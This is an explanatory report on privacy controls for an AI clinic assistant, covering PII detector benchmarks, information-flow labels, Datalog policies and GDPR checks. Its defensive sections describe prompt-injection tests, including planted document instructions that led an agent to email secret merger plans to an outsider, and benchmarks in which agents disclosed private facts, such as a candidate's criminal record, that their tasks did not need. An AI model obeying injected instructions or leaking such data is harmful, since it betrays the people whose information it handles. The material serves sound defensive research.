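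*GLiNER2-PII* (Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney, 2026) describes a small recogniser of the same name that covers 42 types of personal data. Its developers tested it on 200 legal and medical texts from the SPY benchmark, again requiring an exact match. It reached an average F1 of 0.47, ahead of Privacy Filter at 0.37. It found about 70% of the items, but only 35% of what it marked was correct. SPY labels an identifier only if it belongs to the person who wrote the text, so a detector that marks a doctor's name in a patient's question loses precision even though the name is personal data.

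Hsu and Berlin of Cisco published a detector in October 2026 that covers 12 types of number and address. They ran it and three competitors on 100,000 real conversations between people and a chatbot, and for each type they set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of the conversations. They then measured recall on two synthetic benchmarks, and their detector scored highest in 11 of 14 comparisons. Setting the thresholds on real conversations makes this test closer to a filter's real task than one in which almost every text contains personal data. But the recall figures come from synthetic text, so they may be too high for real messages.

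### Why the scores differ so much

The same detector can look excellent or useless depending on the test. These are recall figures for Privacy Filter:

| Test | What counts as found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses in synthetic text (Hsu and Berlin) | The right type anywhere in the text | 99% |
| Synthetic clinical search queries (Burkin) | Any overlap, any type | 70% |
| Legal questions (Zaratiana and colleagues) | Exact position and type | 64% |
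| Most sensitive types in *REDACT* (Vats and colleagues) | Any overlap, right type | 57% |
| Nursing notes (Burkin) | Any overlap, any type | 33% |
| Discharge summaries (Burkin) | Any overlap, any type | 29% |

Much of the range comes from the text and the types of data. Email addresses have a distinctive form, while nursing notes are full of abbreviations and fragments. Burkin's results had the lowest recall in the table despite the most lenient scoring, so strict scoring can't explain them.

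The matching rule still affects scores. On *REDACT*, Privacy Filter's F1 fell from 0.512 to 0.171 when a result had to match exactly. Some of these errors may be harmless. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (Sadani and Kumar, 2026) reports that Privacy Filter sometimes includes the space before a name. An extra space makes no difference to a filter that blocks the whole message, but a filter that deletes the marked text could leave part of a name behind if it marks too little.

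Benchmarks also disagree about what a detector should find. One dataset, AI4Privacy, labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. Hsu and Berlin had a language model relabel the dataset under written definitions that usually require such context. They then scored the same outputs against both sets of labels:

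| Type | Cisco detector, new labels | Cisco detector, original labels | NVIDIA GLiNER, new labels | NVIDIA GLiNER, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | 98% | 96% | 69% | 57% |
| Phone number | 90% | 80% | 81% | 74% |
| Tax number | 85% | 39% | 64% | 24% |
| Social security number | 92% | 24% | 49% | 13% |

The new labels favour Cisco's detector, which learned from the same definitions, but it also outperformed NVIDIA's on all four types under the original labels. Two other language models reviewed a sample of the labels that Hsu and Berlin had removed, and agreed with 68% and 72% of the removals. The new labels are therefore probably better than the original ones, but still very open to dispute.

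Human labels can also be incomplete. In Palacios and colleagues' cancer notes, language models marked 414 identifiers that the annotators had missed, and the scoring counted each one as an error. An expert checked 49 of them and confirmed that all were real. A detector's measured precision can therefore be too low, so the clinic should read a sample of the supposed errors before rejecting it.

### Clinical notes

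*REDACT* suggests that a company should prefer language models to older methods, and Palacios and colleagues' results support this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 96% of the identifiers in the cancer notes with 88% precision, while TiDE, a Stanford system that combines rules with a trained recogniser, found 76%. In this test, TiDE didn't have the list of each patient's details that it normally receives.

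Other clinical evidence favours the older methods. Burkin cites a 2023 study by Moore and colleagues in which dictionary tools found 97% of the names in the nursing notes, while a model trained on a different collection of clinical notes found 39%. A trained model therefore can't be assumed to work on unfamiliar text. But in Burkin's own November 2026 test on 889 identifiers from the same nursing notes, another trained model did almost as well as the best dictionary tool.

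| System | Methods | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burkin's toolkit, recall first | Patterns, trained recogniser, language model | 98.9% | 54.3% |
| deid | Patterns, dictionaries with local lists | 97.3% | 72.6% |
| Burkin's toolkit, precision first | Patterns, language model | 96.5% | 83.2% |
| Stanford/Penn de-identifier | Trained recogniser | 96.1% | 63.6% |
| Burkin's toolkit without a language model | Patterns, dictionaries, trained recogniser | 88.3% | 43.0% |
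| GLiNER | Trained recogniser | 76.8% | 11.1% |

The developers of deid built it on these notes, so it probably did better on them than it would elsewhere. On discharge summaries from the same hospital, deid still found 92%, the toolkit's recall-first version found 95%, and the Stanford/Penn model found 74%. Philter found 99%, but with much lower precision than the toolkit. Most of the Stanford/Penn model's misses were names that Burkin had generated to replace ones the hospital had removed, and the model may detect real names more easily.

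The layers in Burkin's toolkit work because they miss different identifiers. On a separate half of the nursing notes, which he used for development, the language model alone found 95.6% of the identifiers and the trained recogniser alone found 87.0%. Together they found 98.7%, mainly because the recogniser caught place names that the language model missed. But their false hits also add up, and precision fell from 87.6% for the language model alone to 57.1% for the two together.

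Having the language model check the results helped when Burkin let it reject only the trained recogniser's findings, and never a place or an organisation. This raised precision by 12 points and lost two of 844 identifiers. When the model reviewed its own findings, it threw out about a quarter of the real identifiers, and precision rose by only 3 points.

### Names, numbers and languages

Small changes in capitalization or punctuation can cause a detector to miss a name. Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, studied 1,000 online tutoring sessions that the platform had already processed with Presidio and additional rules of its own. That system had missed 159 names. Presidio marks the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia", and finds "Alex" in "Hi Alex," but not without the comma. A patient typing on a phone may well leave out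 capitals and commas too.

A detector can also flag names that don't refer to real people. The tutoring sessions included word problems such as "If Alex has 5 apples", and the system often treated Alex as a real person.

Numbers caused far more false hits. In sessions that contained only three real dates, Presidio wrongly marked 3,386 pieces of text as dates. It also wrongly marked 344 as driving licence numbers. Fractions such as 4/12 look like dates, and at the clinic, doses and blood pressure readings could cause the same problem.

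Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, reduced the false dates to 16 when the prompt stated which parts of a session were mathematics. Its overall precision was 89%, against 25% for Presidio, and both found about three-quarters of the personal data. Another language-model process created the correct answers, which may have favoured Gemini, but that is probably not the main cause of such a large difference.

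Results in English may not carry over to other languages. On card, social security and tax numbers, Hsu and Berlin's detector found all the English examples that both sets of labels agreed on, but only 65% of those in Hindi and in Telugu. NVIDIA's GLiNER fell from 66% in English to 41% in Hindi. Language models did better than the other detectors in all 25 languages of *REDACT*. Rules also have to be adapted to each language, because a rule that requires the word "passport" near a number will miss the number in a message that says "Reisepass" instead.

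### How many flags are wrong

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose the clinic's assistant sends 100,000 messages, of which 1% disclose personal data they shouldn't. A detector with a recall of 0.75 catches 750 of the 1,000 violations and misses 250. If it also flags 2% of the harmless messages by mistake, that adds

$$99{,}000 \times 0.02 = 1{,}980$$

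wrong flags. Only 27% of the flagged messages are real violations. If a person needs two minutes to review each message, the wrong flags alone take 66 hours.

| False-positive rate | Violations caught | Violations missed | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 750 | 250 | 1,980 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 750 | 250 | 99 | 88% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, reviewing the wrong flags takes just over three hours. But if only one message in 1,000 is a violation, the same detector catches 75 violations and wrongly flags about 100 messages, so again most of its flags are wrong.

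The limit Hsu and Berlin used applies to each type of data separately. If a detector looks for all 12 types and wrongly flags a different 0.1% of the messages for each, the total rises to 1.2%, or 1,188 wrong flags in the clinic's example. The total would be lower if the detector wrongly flagged some of the same messages for several types. When a developer quotes a false-positive rate, the clinic should ask whether it covers one type or all of them together.

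These numbers also rest on the assumption that whatever the detector marks is a violation. A reminder to Dana Reyes that includes her own name contains personal data but is not a violation. The filter has to check the recipient as well as the detector's result, or it will flag almost every email the clinic sends.

### Choosing a threshold

Most trained recognisers give each result a score, and the filter acts only on scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more violations but produces more false positives. When Hsu and Berlin raised the false-positive limit from 0.1% to 0.5%, their detector's recall on phone numbers in AI4Privacy rose from 90.4% to 99.1%.

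If 1,000 of 100,000 messages contained violations, all of them phone numbers, the looser limit would catch 87 more violations and wrongly flag 396 more messages, or between four and five wrong flags for every extra violation caught. The change makes sense if leaking a phone number does more harm than delaying five ordinary messages, which is probably true for a patient hiding from a violent partner but not for most other people.

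The clinic can set a different threshold for each type of data and each tool, with a low one for `export_records` and a higher one for appointment reminders. It should choose these values using a large sample of its own messages. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 1,000 harmless messages would produce only about one wrong flag, too few to measure the rate.

Several of the detectors that Hsu and Berlin tested gave the maximum score to so many conversations that no threshold could have limited their flags to 0.1% of the total. A score of 0.9 also doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance that the detector is right, so the clinic can't copy a threshold from one detector to another.

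### Blocking, redacting or substituting

When a detector flags text as personal data, the filter can block the whole message, redact the text with a label such as `[NAME]`, or replace it with a realistic fake value. This choice affects how much harm the detector's misses cause.

Suppose an email contains three identifiers, and the detector finds each one with a probability of 0.75, independently of the others. It finds at least one with probability

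$$1 - 0.25^3 \approx 0.98$$

so a filter that blocks on any hit stops the email about 98% of the time. Redaction removes all three only if the detector finds all three, which happens with probability 0.75³, or about 42%. In reality misses tend to occur together, for example when someone writes every name in lower case, so blocking would do somewhat worse than 98% and redaction somewhat better than 42%. Blocking is still much safer with an imperfect detector, though it also stops the harmless part of the message.

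Redaction can also fail when the detector has found every identifier. Dana Reyes's employer, for example, would recognise her even without her name, so the filter should block that email or escalate it. Redaction works better for logs and internal summaries, whose readers don't need to know who the patient is. It should only apply to free text, because replacing the value of `to` or `patient_id` with a label would make the tool call fail.

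Replacing personal data with fake values keeps the text readable, which helps with research data and software tests, but it doesn't improve detection. Sadani and Kumar ran Privacy Filter on 100 synthetic documents, then either redacted the values it detected or replaced them with fakes. About 25% of the real values remained in the text either way. Their measure doesn't capture that a reader may not recognise a remaining real name among fake ones, though it would be obvious among redaction labels.

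Replacing personal data with fake values also keeps text more useful for training than redacting it does. In another test, Sadani and Kumar trained recognisers on redacted, substituted and original documents, then tested them on original text. The F1 score was zero after training on redacted text, 0.656 with fake values and 0.960 with the originals.

Fake values are dangerous in live actions. If the filter replaced the date in an appointment reminder, the patient would arrive on the wrong day, and if it replaced a birth date that the assistant was adding to a medical file, staff might later rely on the false date. The clinic should therefore substitute values only in copies of its data. If an action needs the real value but the recipient shouldn't have it, the clinic should block or escalate the call.

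## Following personal data to its recipient

Even a perfect detector would mark the same words in an email to Dana Reyes's doctor and an email to her employer, though only the email to her employer would wrong her. To treat the two differently, a filter must also check who will receive the information and on what terms.

### Five parameters of a disclosure

The theory of contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information. A flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient expects a physician, but not a bank's loan officer, to have.

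The theory describes each flow of information by five parameters, which *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists as sender, recipient, data subject, information type and transmission principle. The data subject is the person the information is about. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information may be shared, such as confidentiality or the patient's consent.

Suppose the clinic's assistant sends the same sentence to three recipients: "Dana Reyes has infusions every Thursday and can't work on those days until March."

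| Parameter | Treating doctor | Insurer | Employer | Can the action record hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The clinic | The clinic | The clinic | Yes |
| Recipient | Dr Osei | Her health insurer | Northgate's HR office | The address, yes; the role, if the clinic keeps a directory |
| Subject | Dana Reyes | Dana Reyes | Dana Reyes | Partly: `patient_id`, but the text may mention other people |
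| Information type | Treatment and work schedule | Treatment and work schedule | Treatment and work schedule | Partly: through a detector or a label from the source |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for her care | To settle a claim | Only with her permission | Partly: an open referral, an open claim or a signed consent |
| Appropriate? | Yes | Only the treatment dates | No | No, this takes a norm |

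The text is identical in all three emails, so no analysis of the text alone can tell them apart. The insurer's case is the hardest because the insurer needs the infusion dates to pay the claim but has no use for her work schedule.

The record can show that a claim is open, but not what the insurer will do with the dates afterwards. The flow controls in *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, likewise stop applying once the data is delivered.

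Researchers have written norms like these as logical formulas and applied them to HIPAA. The formulas are harder to apply to a language model's output, because the model reads from several sources before it writes and its text doesn't show which source each fact came from.

### Attaching, carrying and checking a label

Data labels address this problem. A label is a tag that software attaches to data at its source and that stays with the data from then on. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built labels into FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft. In FIDES, a confidentiality label can be a list of the people who may read the data. The method has three steps:

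1. **Attach.** When a tool returns data, code around the tool adds the label. The clinic could label a patient's file with its staff, the patient and her treating doctor. A label can also cover a single field, so the insurer could be a reader of the treatment dates but not of the notes.
2. **Carry.** The model's context is everything it has read so far. Its label lists only the people who may read all of it, and whatever the model writes gets the same label.
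3. **Check.** Before an outgoing call runs, code compares its recipients with the label.

In symbols, if the context has the set of readers C and a new tool result has the set R, the context's new label and the condition for sending are

$$C' = C \cap R \qquad\qquad \text{recipients} \subseteq C'$$

Here is the run in which the assistant answers Northgate's letter about Dana Reyes's absences:

| Event | Who may read the new data | Who may read the whole context |
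|---|---|---|
| A receptionist asks for a reply to the letter | Anyone | Anyone |
| The clinic's software adds the letter to the prompt | Staff, Northgate | Staff, Northgate |
| `lookup_patient` returns the file | Staff, Dana Reyes, Dr Osei | Staff |
| The model proposes an email to Northgate | – | Staff, so the filter blocks the email |

Because the check doesn't use the email's body, it would also block "Dana is with us every Thursday until March", and it would work the same way if the model translated or encoded the text.

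But the label covers only data that came from a labelled source. By default, FIDES treats the user's messages as public, so if the receptionist had typed the diagnosis into her request and the model had never opened the file, the email to Northgate would have passed. The clinic could label her messages as staff-only, but then the assistant could never write to anyone outside the clinic.

The guarantee also doesn't cover leaks through the agent's choices, such as whether it replies at all. Only enforcing a hyperproperty can rule these out. Costa and colleagues don't try to prevent them because that would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent has called a tool that may read confidential data.

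### Hiding data from the model

Labels on their own would make many agents useless. Suppose a receptionist asks the assistant to send Dana Reyes's file to Dr Osei and then to email a supplier about a late delivery. Once the file is in the context, the filter blocks the email to the supplier, even though it has nothing to do with Reyes.

FIDES can avoid this by storing the file in a variable. The model receives only the variable's name, such as `#file_1`, so the context's label doesn't change. To send the file, the model puts that name in the call, and code replaces it with the contents and checks their label. Dr Osei is a permitted reader, so his email goes out. The supplier's email also passes because the model wrote it without reading the file.

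When the model needs information from the file, FIDES can give the file to another language model that has no tools and restrict its answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. A policy may place fewer restrictions on this short answer than on the file, because one word can't contain an attacker's instructions. That argument is weaker for privacy, because a one-word answer to "Is Dana Reyes having infusions?" can reveal exactly what her employer shouldn't learn.

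Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without label checks, an ordinary agent carried out 152 of the attackers' injected tasks. With the checks, neither the ordinary agent nor FIDES carried out any. The percentage of legitimate tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it was:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
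| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With the checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more of the tasks on average than the ordinary agent, and 16 points more with o1, a model trained to reason at length.

These results are only indirect evidence for the clinic. The tests measured prompt injection, not whether a disclosure was appropriate, and much of the loss came from a different label, which marks data as trusted or untrusted. For example, many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the checks forbid because an attacker could have written them. Confidentiality labels spread in the same way, though, so a clinic should expect some similar loss.

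### Labels as Datalog rules

A filter can also work out labels from a history of events, without changing how the agent plans. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe FORGE, a monitor that records every message, tool call and result, and which earlier events each one may depend on. Its policies are in Datalog, a database language whose rules derive new facts from known ones. The clinic's policy could look like this, with `:-` meaning "if" and a comma meaning "and":

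```
HasDataOn(e, p) :- PatientFile(e, p).
HasDataOn(e, p) :- DependsOn(e, f), HasDataOn(f, p).

Deny(a) :- EmailTo(a, r), HasDataOn(a, p), not MayReceive(r, p).
```

The first line labels an event e with patient p if e returned p's file. The next line passes the label to every event that depends on a labelled one. The last line blocks an email a to recipient r if a is labelled with p and the clinic hasn't listed r as allowed to receive data on p.

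In the Northgate run, the email depends on the model's message, which depends on the result of `lookup_patient`, so the label reaches the email in two steps. Northgate isn't on the list for Dana Reyes, so the monitor blocks the email. An email to Dr Osei from the same session would pass, because this policy labels patient files but not employers' letters. With the reader lists in the earlier table, the filter would have blocked the email to Dr Osei too.

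The policy works only if the history is complete, because a missing dependency can let through an email that should be blocked. A surplus dependency causes unnecessary blocking. FORGE also doesn't cover actions that bypass the tools and web libraries it monitors.

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE against a leak by planting instructions in a document that told an agent to email secret merger plans to an outsider. With only a written warning in its prompt, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With FORGE, it sent them in none of the five trials under any of three policy settings, and it completed an ordinary email task every time. Five trials with one small model, GPT-4.1-mini, are too few to estimate a failure rate.

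They also compared two policies on AgentDojo, each with and without a reminder of the user's request after every batch of tool results. With the reminder alone, the agent completed 83.7% of its tasks and 14.1% of attacks succeeded. Adding the policy from FIDES to the reminder reduced successful attacks to 0.6%, but the agent completed only 33.2% of its tasks. With the reminder and a more specific policy, which checked whether the user had asked for each action and where its target came from, the agent completed 62.5% of its tasks and 0.9% of attacks succeeded.

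The comparison puts FIDES at a slight disadvantage because the test used AgentDojo's own agent, which probably didn't hide data in variables. It is still good evidence that a policy about particular actions and arguments blocks fewer tasks than one that restricts everything the agent does after reading a certain kind of text. But the more specific policy still stopped the agent from completing about a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise complete.

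### When everything ends up with a label

Both designs assume that anything the model writes may depend on everything it has read. If the assistant opens Dana Reyes's file and then Mr Lee's, its next email gets labels for both patients, and the filter won't let it go to Mr Lee, even if the whole message is "The clinic is closed on Monday."

This problem is called label creep. *APPA* (2026) includes a proof that, under its rules, each new read either leaves the context's label unchanged or makes it stricter. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found in simulations that the number of agents and how they divide up the tools strongly affect how far labels spread. Better design reduced the loss of useful work but couldn't eliminate it.

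The clinic can still design the assistant to start a new session for each patient, so that Mr Lee's email never depends on Dana Reyes's file. It can also have the assistant answer employers without opening any file. Costa and colleagues mention a related method that identifies which messages influenced a reply, then generates the reply again from those messages alone, so the new reply gets a less restrictive label.

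Some labelled information eventually has to leave the system. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the standard exception, declassification, which permits a specified release of sensitive information. According to *Agent libOS*, earlier research classifies these permissions by what may be released, who may release it, where and when. For example, the clinic might let billing staff send treatment dates to the insurer on file while a claim is open.

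Code can check the staff member's role, the address and the claim. It can't check whether an email the model wrote contains only treatment dates, but a fixed template avoids that problem:

```
Dates of treatment for claim {claim_id}: {dates}
```

Someone at the clinic still had to decide that an insurer may have these dates, because the rule can only apply a decision that a person has already made. If a request doesn't fit the template, the rule has no decision to apply.

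For free text, a person or a model judge has to make the decision. Palumbo and colleagues used a judge with OpenClaw, a personal assistant. In their example, a manager asks whether Alex, an employee, is free that week. The assistant's draft mentions doctor's appointments, dinner with his parents and stress over a failed pitch. The judge detects reasons for his absence, so the monitor rejects the draft. The model then rewrites it using only the rejected text and the explanation for the rejection, and the new version gives just the times he is free or busy.

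Palumbo and colleagues didn't measure how often the judge is wrong, and they acknowledge that each miss is a privacy breach. The instruction may also be too narrow for a clinic, because the clinic's name alone can reveal the reason that the text leaves out.

A more cautious design never lets a model approve a release. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a language model can point to evidence in the text, but fixed conditions decide whether the text may leave, and the labels stay on when their sources disagree. *Agent libOS* similarly uses classifiers only to block or escalate. This way, a rule can still block an email that a classifier misses, but more emails have to wait for a person to review them.

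### How often agents disclose too much

Agents without such a filter still disclose a good deal of information that their task doesn't require. An early benchmark, *PrivacyLens* (2024), could measure this only partly, because a GPT-4 agent produced the earlier steps of each task and the models under test carried out only the final action.

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on whole tasks in working copies of Reddit, a shopping site and the software platform GitLab. Each of the 246 tasks came with a chat, email or note that contained both useful information and private facts the task didn't need. In one task, an agent asked to comment on a colleague's code also mentioned someone's upcoming absence. GPT-4o judged whether each action disclosed any of these private facts.

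Agents based on GPT-4o disclosed unnecessary information in 36% of tasks, and those based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 10%. A prompt that explained what to leave out, with worked examples, cut these rates to 8.5% and 6.5%, but GPT-4o's task success fell from 45.5% to 41.5%. The prompt helped much more with some tasks than with others. Of the 96 tasks that involved writing a Reddit post, at least one model leaked in 89 without the prompt and 18 with it. For GitLab comments, the number rose from 10 to 11 out of 20.

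Those models are now old, but the problem persists in newer ones. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, tested 12 agents on 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and a calendar. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks for an email to a hiring manager about the candidates. GPT-6 Astra included a note about one candidate's criminal record, which the manager had no authority to receive. These are the results for six of the agents:

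| Model and agent framework | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

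These percentages greatly overstate how often agents leak data in ordinary work. Guo and colleagues had a language model rewrite the instructions to make leaks more likely, for example by asking for exact quotations, and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked data. The agents also didn't receive the privacy policy they were supposed to follow. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which presents a similar benchmark, AgentCIBench, warns against treating its leak rates as estimates of real harm.

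Averaged over the 12 agents, credit card details leaked 17.1% of the time and social security numbers 29.4%, but booking details leaked 76.5% of the time and personal preferences 84.7%. The agents therefore leaked data with no fixed format much more often than the data that patterns find most easily. A filter that searches only for card and social security numbers would add protection only for the data that leaked least often.

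Calendars had the highest average leak rate of any source, so the clinic should label its appointment calendar as well as its patient files. The calendar alone shows where Dana Reyes is on Thursdays.

### Disagreement about the norms

Someone has to decide which disclosures are wrong, and people disagree. When Guo and colleagues had a person review a sample of their protected facts, the reviewer thought it was appropriate for a hotel to receive some of a guest's preferences, because staff could then give better service. The reviewer also thought a scholarship committee might need a detailed academic record, but saw no problem with withholding a colleague's transgender history from an introduction.

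The reviewer agreed with the labels on 94.3% of the 157 protected facts in the sample. That figure probably understates how much people disagree, because Guo and colleagues had already removed many contested cases. They kept a fact only if a language model judged its disclosure inappropriate from three viewpoints: very protective of privacy, pragmatic and unconcerned. *PrivacyLens* covers only American norms, and *Capable but Careless* notes that judgements may differ between cultures, organisations and individual users.

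This is a serious objection to any universal list of forbidden disclosures. It has much less force against a clinic's appointment assistant, which has few kinds of recipient and a limited set of tasks. *Capable but Careless* recommends adapting the norms to the people a system serves, and an organisation can do that in a short table:

| Recipient | May receive | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's address on file | Her appointments and results | She hasn't withdrawn consent to email |
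| A treating doctor | Her medical file | An open referral |
| Her insurer | Treatment dates and billing codes | An open claim |
| Her employer | Dates of attendance | Her signed consent for that employer |
| Anyone else | Nothing | The privacy officer can make an exception |

Every condition here is a fact the clinic's software can store, so the table can supply the `MayReceive` lists in the Datalog policy, one for each type of data. Patients can also change their own entries. A patient may want her husband to receive her appointment reminders, or she may be hiding her treatment from him.

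The filter enforces the table even if the clinic chose its rules badly. If the table lets insurers have more data than they need, the filter will let the agent send them too much every time. Writing a table for a general personal assistant is harder still, because the assistant writes to friends, relatives, employers and strangers about almost anything, and its owner can't list in advance what each of them may know.

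## Turning GDPR duties into checks

The clinic can choose most of its own norms about who may receive what information, but if it opens a branch in Dublin, it must follow the GDPR for that branch's patients. To turn a GDPR duty into a rule, someone has to name the article, identify the fact it depends on, make sure software records that fact, and write a condition that tests it.

### An early attempt

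Arfelt, Basin and Debois (2019), in *Monitoring the GDPR*, went through the regulation's 99 articles and translated parts of eight into formulas that a program can check against a log. This one, slightly simplified, covers consent and its withdrawal:

```
use(data, person) IMPLIES
     ONCE legal_grounds(person, data)
  OR (NOT revoke(person, data) SINCE consent(person, data))
```

Any use of someone's data needs either an earlier claim of another legal ground or a consent that the person has not withdrawn since.

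They tried the formulas on a log of 12,151 events from a foundation that awards grants to develop the legal and architectural professions. The log contained entries such as "Application received" instead of GDPR terms, so they first had to work out what each entry meant in law. "Application received" counted as consent because applicants had to tick a consent box to submit the form.

The check found 17 violations. The foundation had never deleted eight withdrawn applications, and it had received seven bank account numbers before it approved the grants. It also made one payment without a recorded approval and recorded another after closing the file. The log is older than the GDPR, so these rules did not yet apply to the foundation.

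Arfelt and colleagues could not check every GDPR duty. Their formula for storage limits requires that collected data is eventually deleted, and the one for data minimisation requires that it is eventually used. No log can show a violation of either, because the deletion or use could still happen later. They classed the articles on purpose limitation and automated decisions as needing human interpretation, and breach notices and transfers abroad as duties of the organisation, unrelated to what its software does.

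When an AI agent sends a file to a company abroad, it makes a tool call, which a filter can block. The other duties become easier to check once someone replaces "eventually" with a date and writes down each tool's purpose.

### The duties, article by article

| Duty | Fact it turns on | Where the clinic records it | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent (Articles 6(1)(a) and 7) | Whether this patient agrees to this purpose | Consent log, which only the consent form can change | Block unless the latest entry is "given" |
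| Purpose limitation (Article 5(1)(b)) | What the call is for | Table of tools and purposes | Block any tool without a declared purpose |
| Data minimisation (Article 5(1)(c)) | Which types of data the call contains | Data labels or a detector, and a list for each purpose | Block or remove types that are not on the list |
| Storage limitation (Article 5(1)(e)) | How old the data is | Expiry date on each record | Block use after that date, and delete in a daily job |
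| Erasure (Article 17) | Whether the patient has asked, and whether an exception applies | Request log, with a field for exceptions | Block further use, and delete within one month |
| Access (Article 15) | When the patient asked | Request log | Alert staff before one month has passed |
| Transfers abroad (Articles 44 to 49) | The recipient's country and the legal basis for the transfer | Register of vendors and other recipients | Block unless the basis is valid |
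| Breach notice (Article 33) | When the clinic became aware of the breach | Incident log | Alert staff well before 72 hours have passed |
| Automated decisions (Article 22) | Whether the action significantly affects someone | Flag on each tool | Escalate to a person |

### Consent

Suppose the Dublin branch adds a tool that sends a marketing newsletter:

```
RULE newsletter_consent
  IF   tool = "send_newsletter"
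  AND  the latest consent entry for this patient and
       the purpose "marketing" is not "given"
  THEN block
```

A consent rule has to get the person, the purpose and the time right, and published versions have made mistakes with all three. *Consent verification monitoring* (2022) points out that Arfelt and colleagues left out the purpose, so consent to appointment reminders would also permit marketing. Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Enforcing the GDPR*, found that the formulas did not tie a piece of data to the person it came from, so another user's consent could justify its use.

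DAPRECO, a collection of over 900 formulas that covers most of the GDPR, contained the mistake about time. Article 7(1) requires an organisation to be able to prove consent. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) found that DAPRECO's formula for this duty applied only if the person consented at the exact moment of processing. If a patient signed up for a clinic's newsletter on Monday and it went out on Tuesday, the clinic would not have needed proof of consent under that formula.

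Legal experts had reviewed and approved that formula. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić think the experts missed the error because nobody had documented what the terms meant and the notation for time was too complicated. They recommend that a lawyer and an engineer first agree on what every logged event means, then write each rule together. But no lawyer took part in their case study, so their corrections also need legal review.

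### Purpose binding

A purpose binding is a table that assigns each tool to a declared purpose and each purpose to the data it may use. The branch's table could look like this:

| Tool | Purpose | Data the purpose may use |
|---|---|---|
| `lookup_patient` | Care | Contact details, appointments, medical file |
| `send_reminder` | Scheduling | Contact details, appointment times |
| `issue_refund` | Billing | Patient number, amount, payment reference |
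| `export_records` | Reporting | Birth year, postcode area, treatment codes |
| `send_newsletter` | Marketing | Name, email address |

The filter blocks any tool that is not in the table and any call that includes data not allowed for the tool's purpose. The table leaves out `send_email` because a general email tool can serve every purpose. Asking the model to state the purpose of each email wouldn't help much, because the model could state whichever purpose lets the email through. Replacing the general tool with several narrow ones is safer.

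The table records what a tool is for but not why someone used it, so it can't stop a receptionist from opening her neighbour's file out of curiosity.

The data lists also make minimisation checkable. The formula Arfelt and colleagues tried would treat an airline as breaking the law if it asked for an emergency contact and never needed to call the number. With a list, the airline can collect the contact for emergencies, and the filter can block any other use of the number.

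### Erasure, storage limits and deadlines

An erasure request needs one rule to stop further use of the data and a scheduled job to delete it:

```
RULE erasure_requested
  IF   the call uses data about a patient who has asked for erasure
  AND  no recorded exception covers the tool's purpose
  THEN block

EVERY DAY
  delete the data of patients who have asked for erasure,
    except where a recorded exception applies
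  alert the privacy officer to requests open for 20 days
```

Under Article 12(3), the clinic has to respond without undue delay and within one month at most. It can take two more months for complex or numerous requests if it tells the patient why within the first month. Arfelt and colleagues used a limit of 30 days, but a month that starts on 1 February usually has only 28, so a 30-day timer would go off two days late.

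Hublet, Basin and Krstić wrote two versions of the rule, one that erases data immediately and one that waits up to 30 days. They think the immediate version may be closer to the spirit of "without undue delay". Their prototype for web applications can carry out the deletion itself, using data labels to find what a user entered and anything derived from it. An AI agent's summaries and saved files would need similar labels. Otherwise, the clinic would delete the patient's file but keep the agent's summary of it.

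The clinic may also have to report the erasure to other organisations that received the data, which it can find in its log of past disclosures. But none of this, including the timer, starts until someone recognises the request and logs it. The request could be missed if a patient writes "please take me off your books" at the end of an email about parking. A request form helps, but patients don't have to use it.

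Enforcing storage limits requires an expiry date for every record. The clinic's lawyers set a retention period for each type of data, software calculates the expiry date when the data arrives, and the daily job deletes expired records. The filter can also block any use of expired data that the job missed.

Article 33 requires the clinic to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If a log check shows that test results went to the wrong address, software can open an incident with the time and alert staff after 24 and 48 hours. A person has to decide when the clinic became aware of the breach and how serious the risk is. The 72 hours include weekends, so the alerts have to reach someone on duty.

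### Transfers abroad

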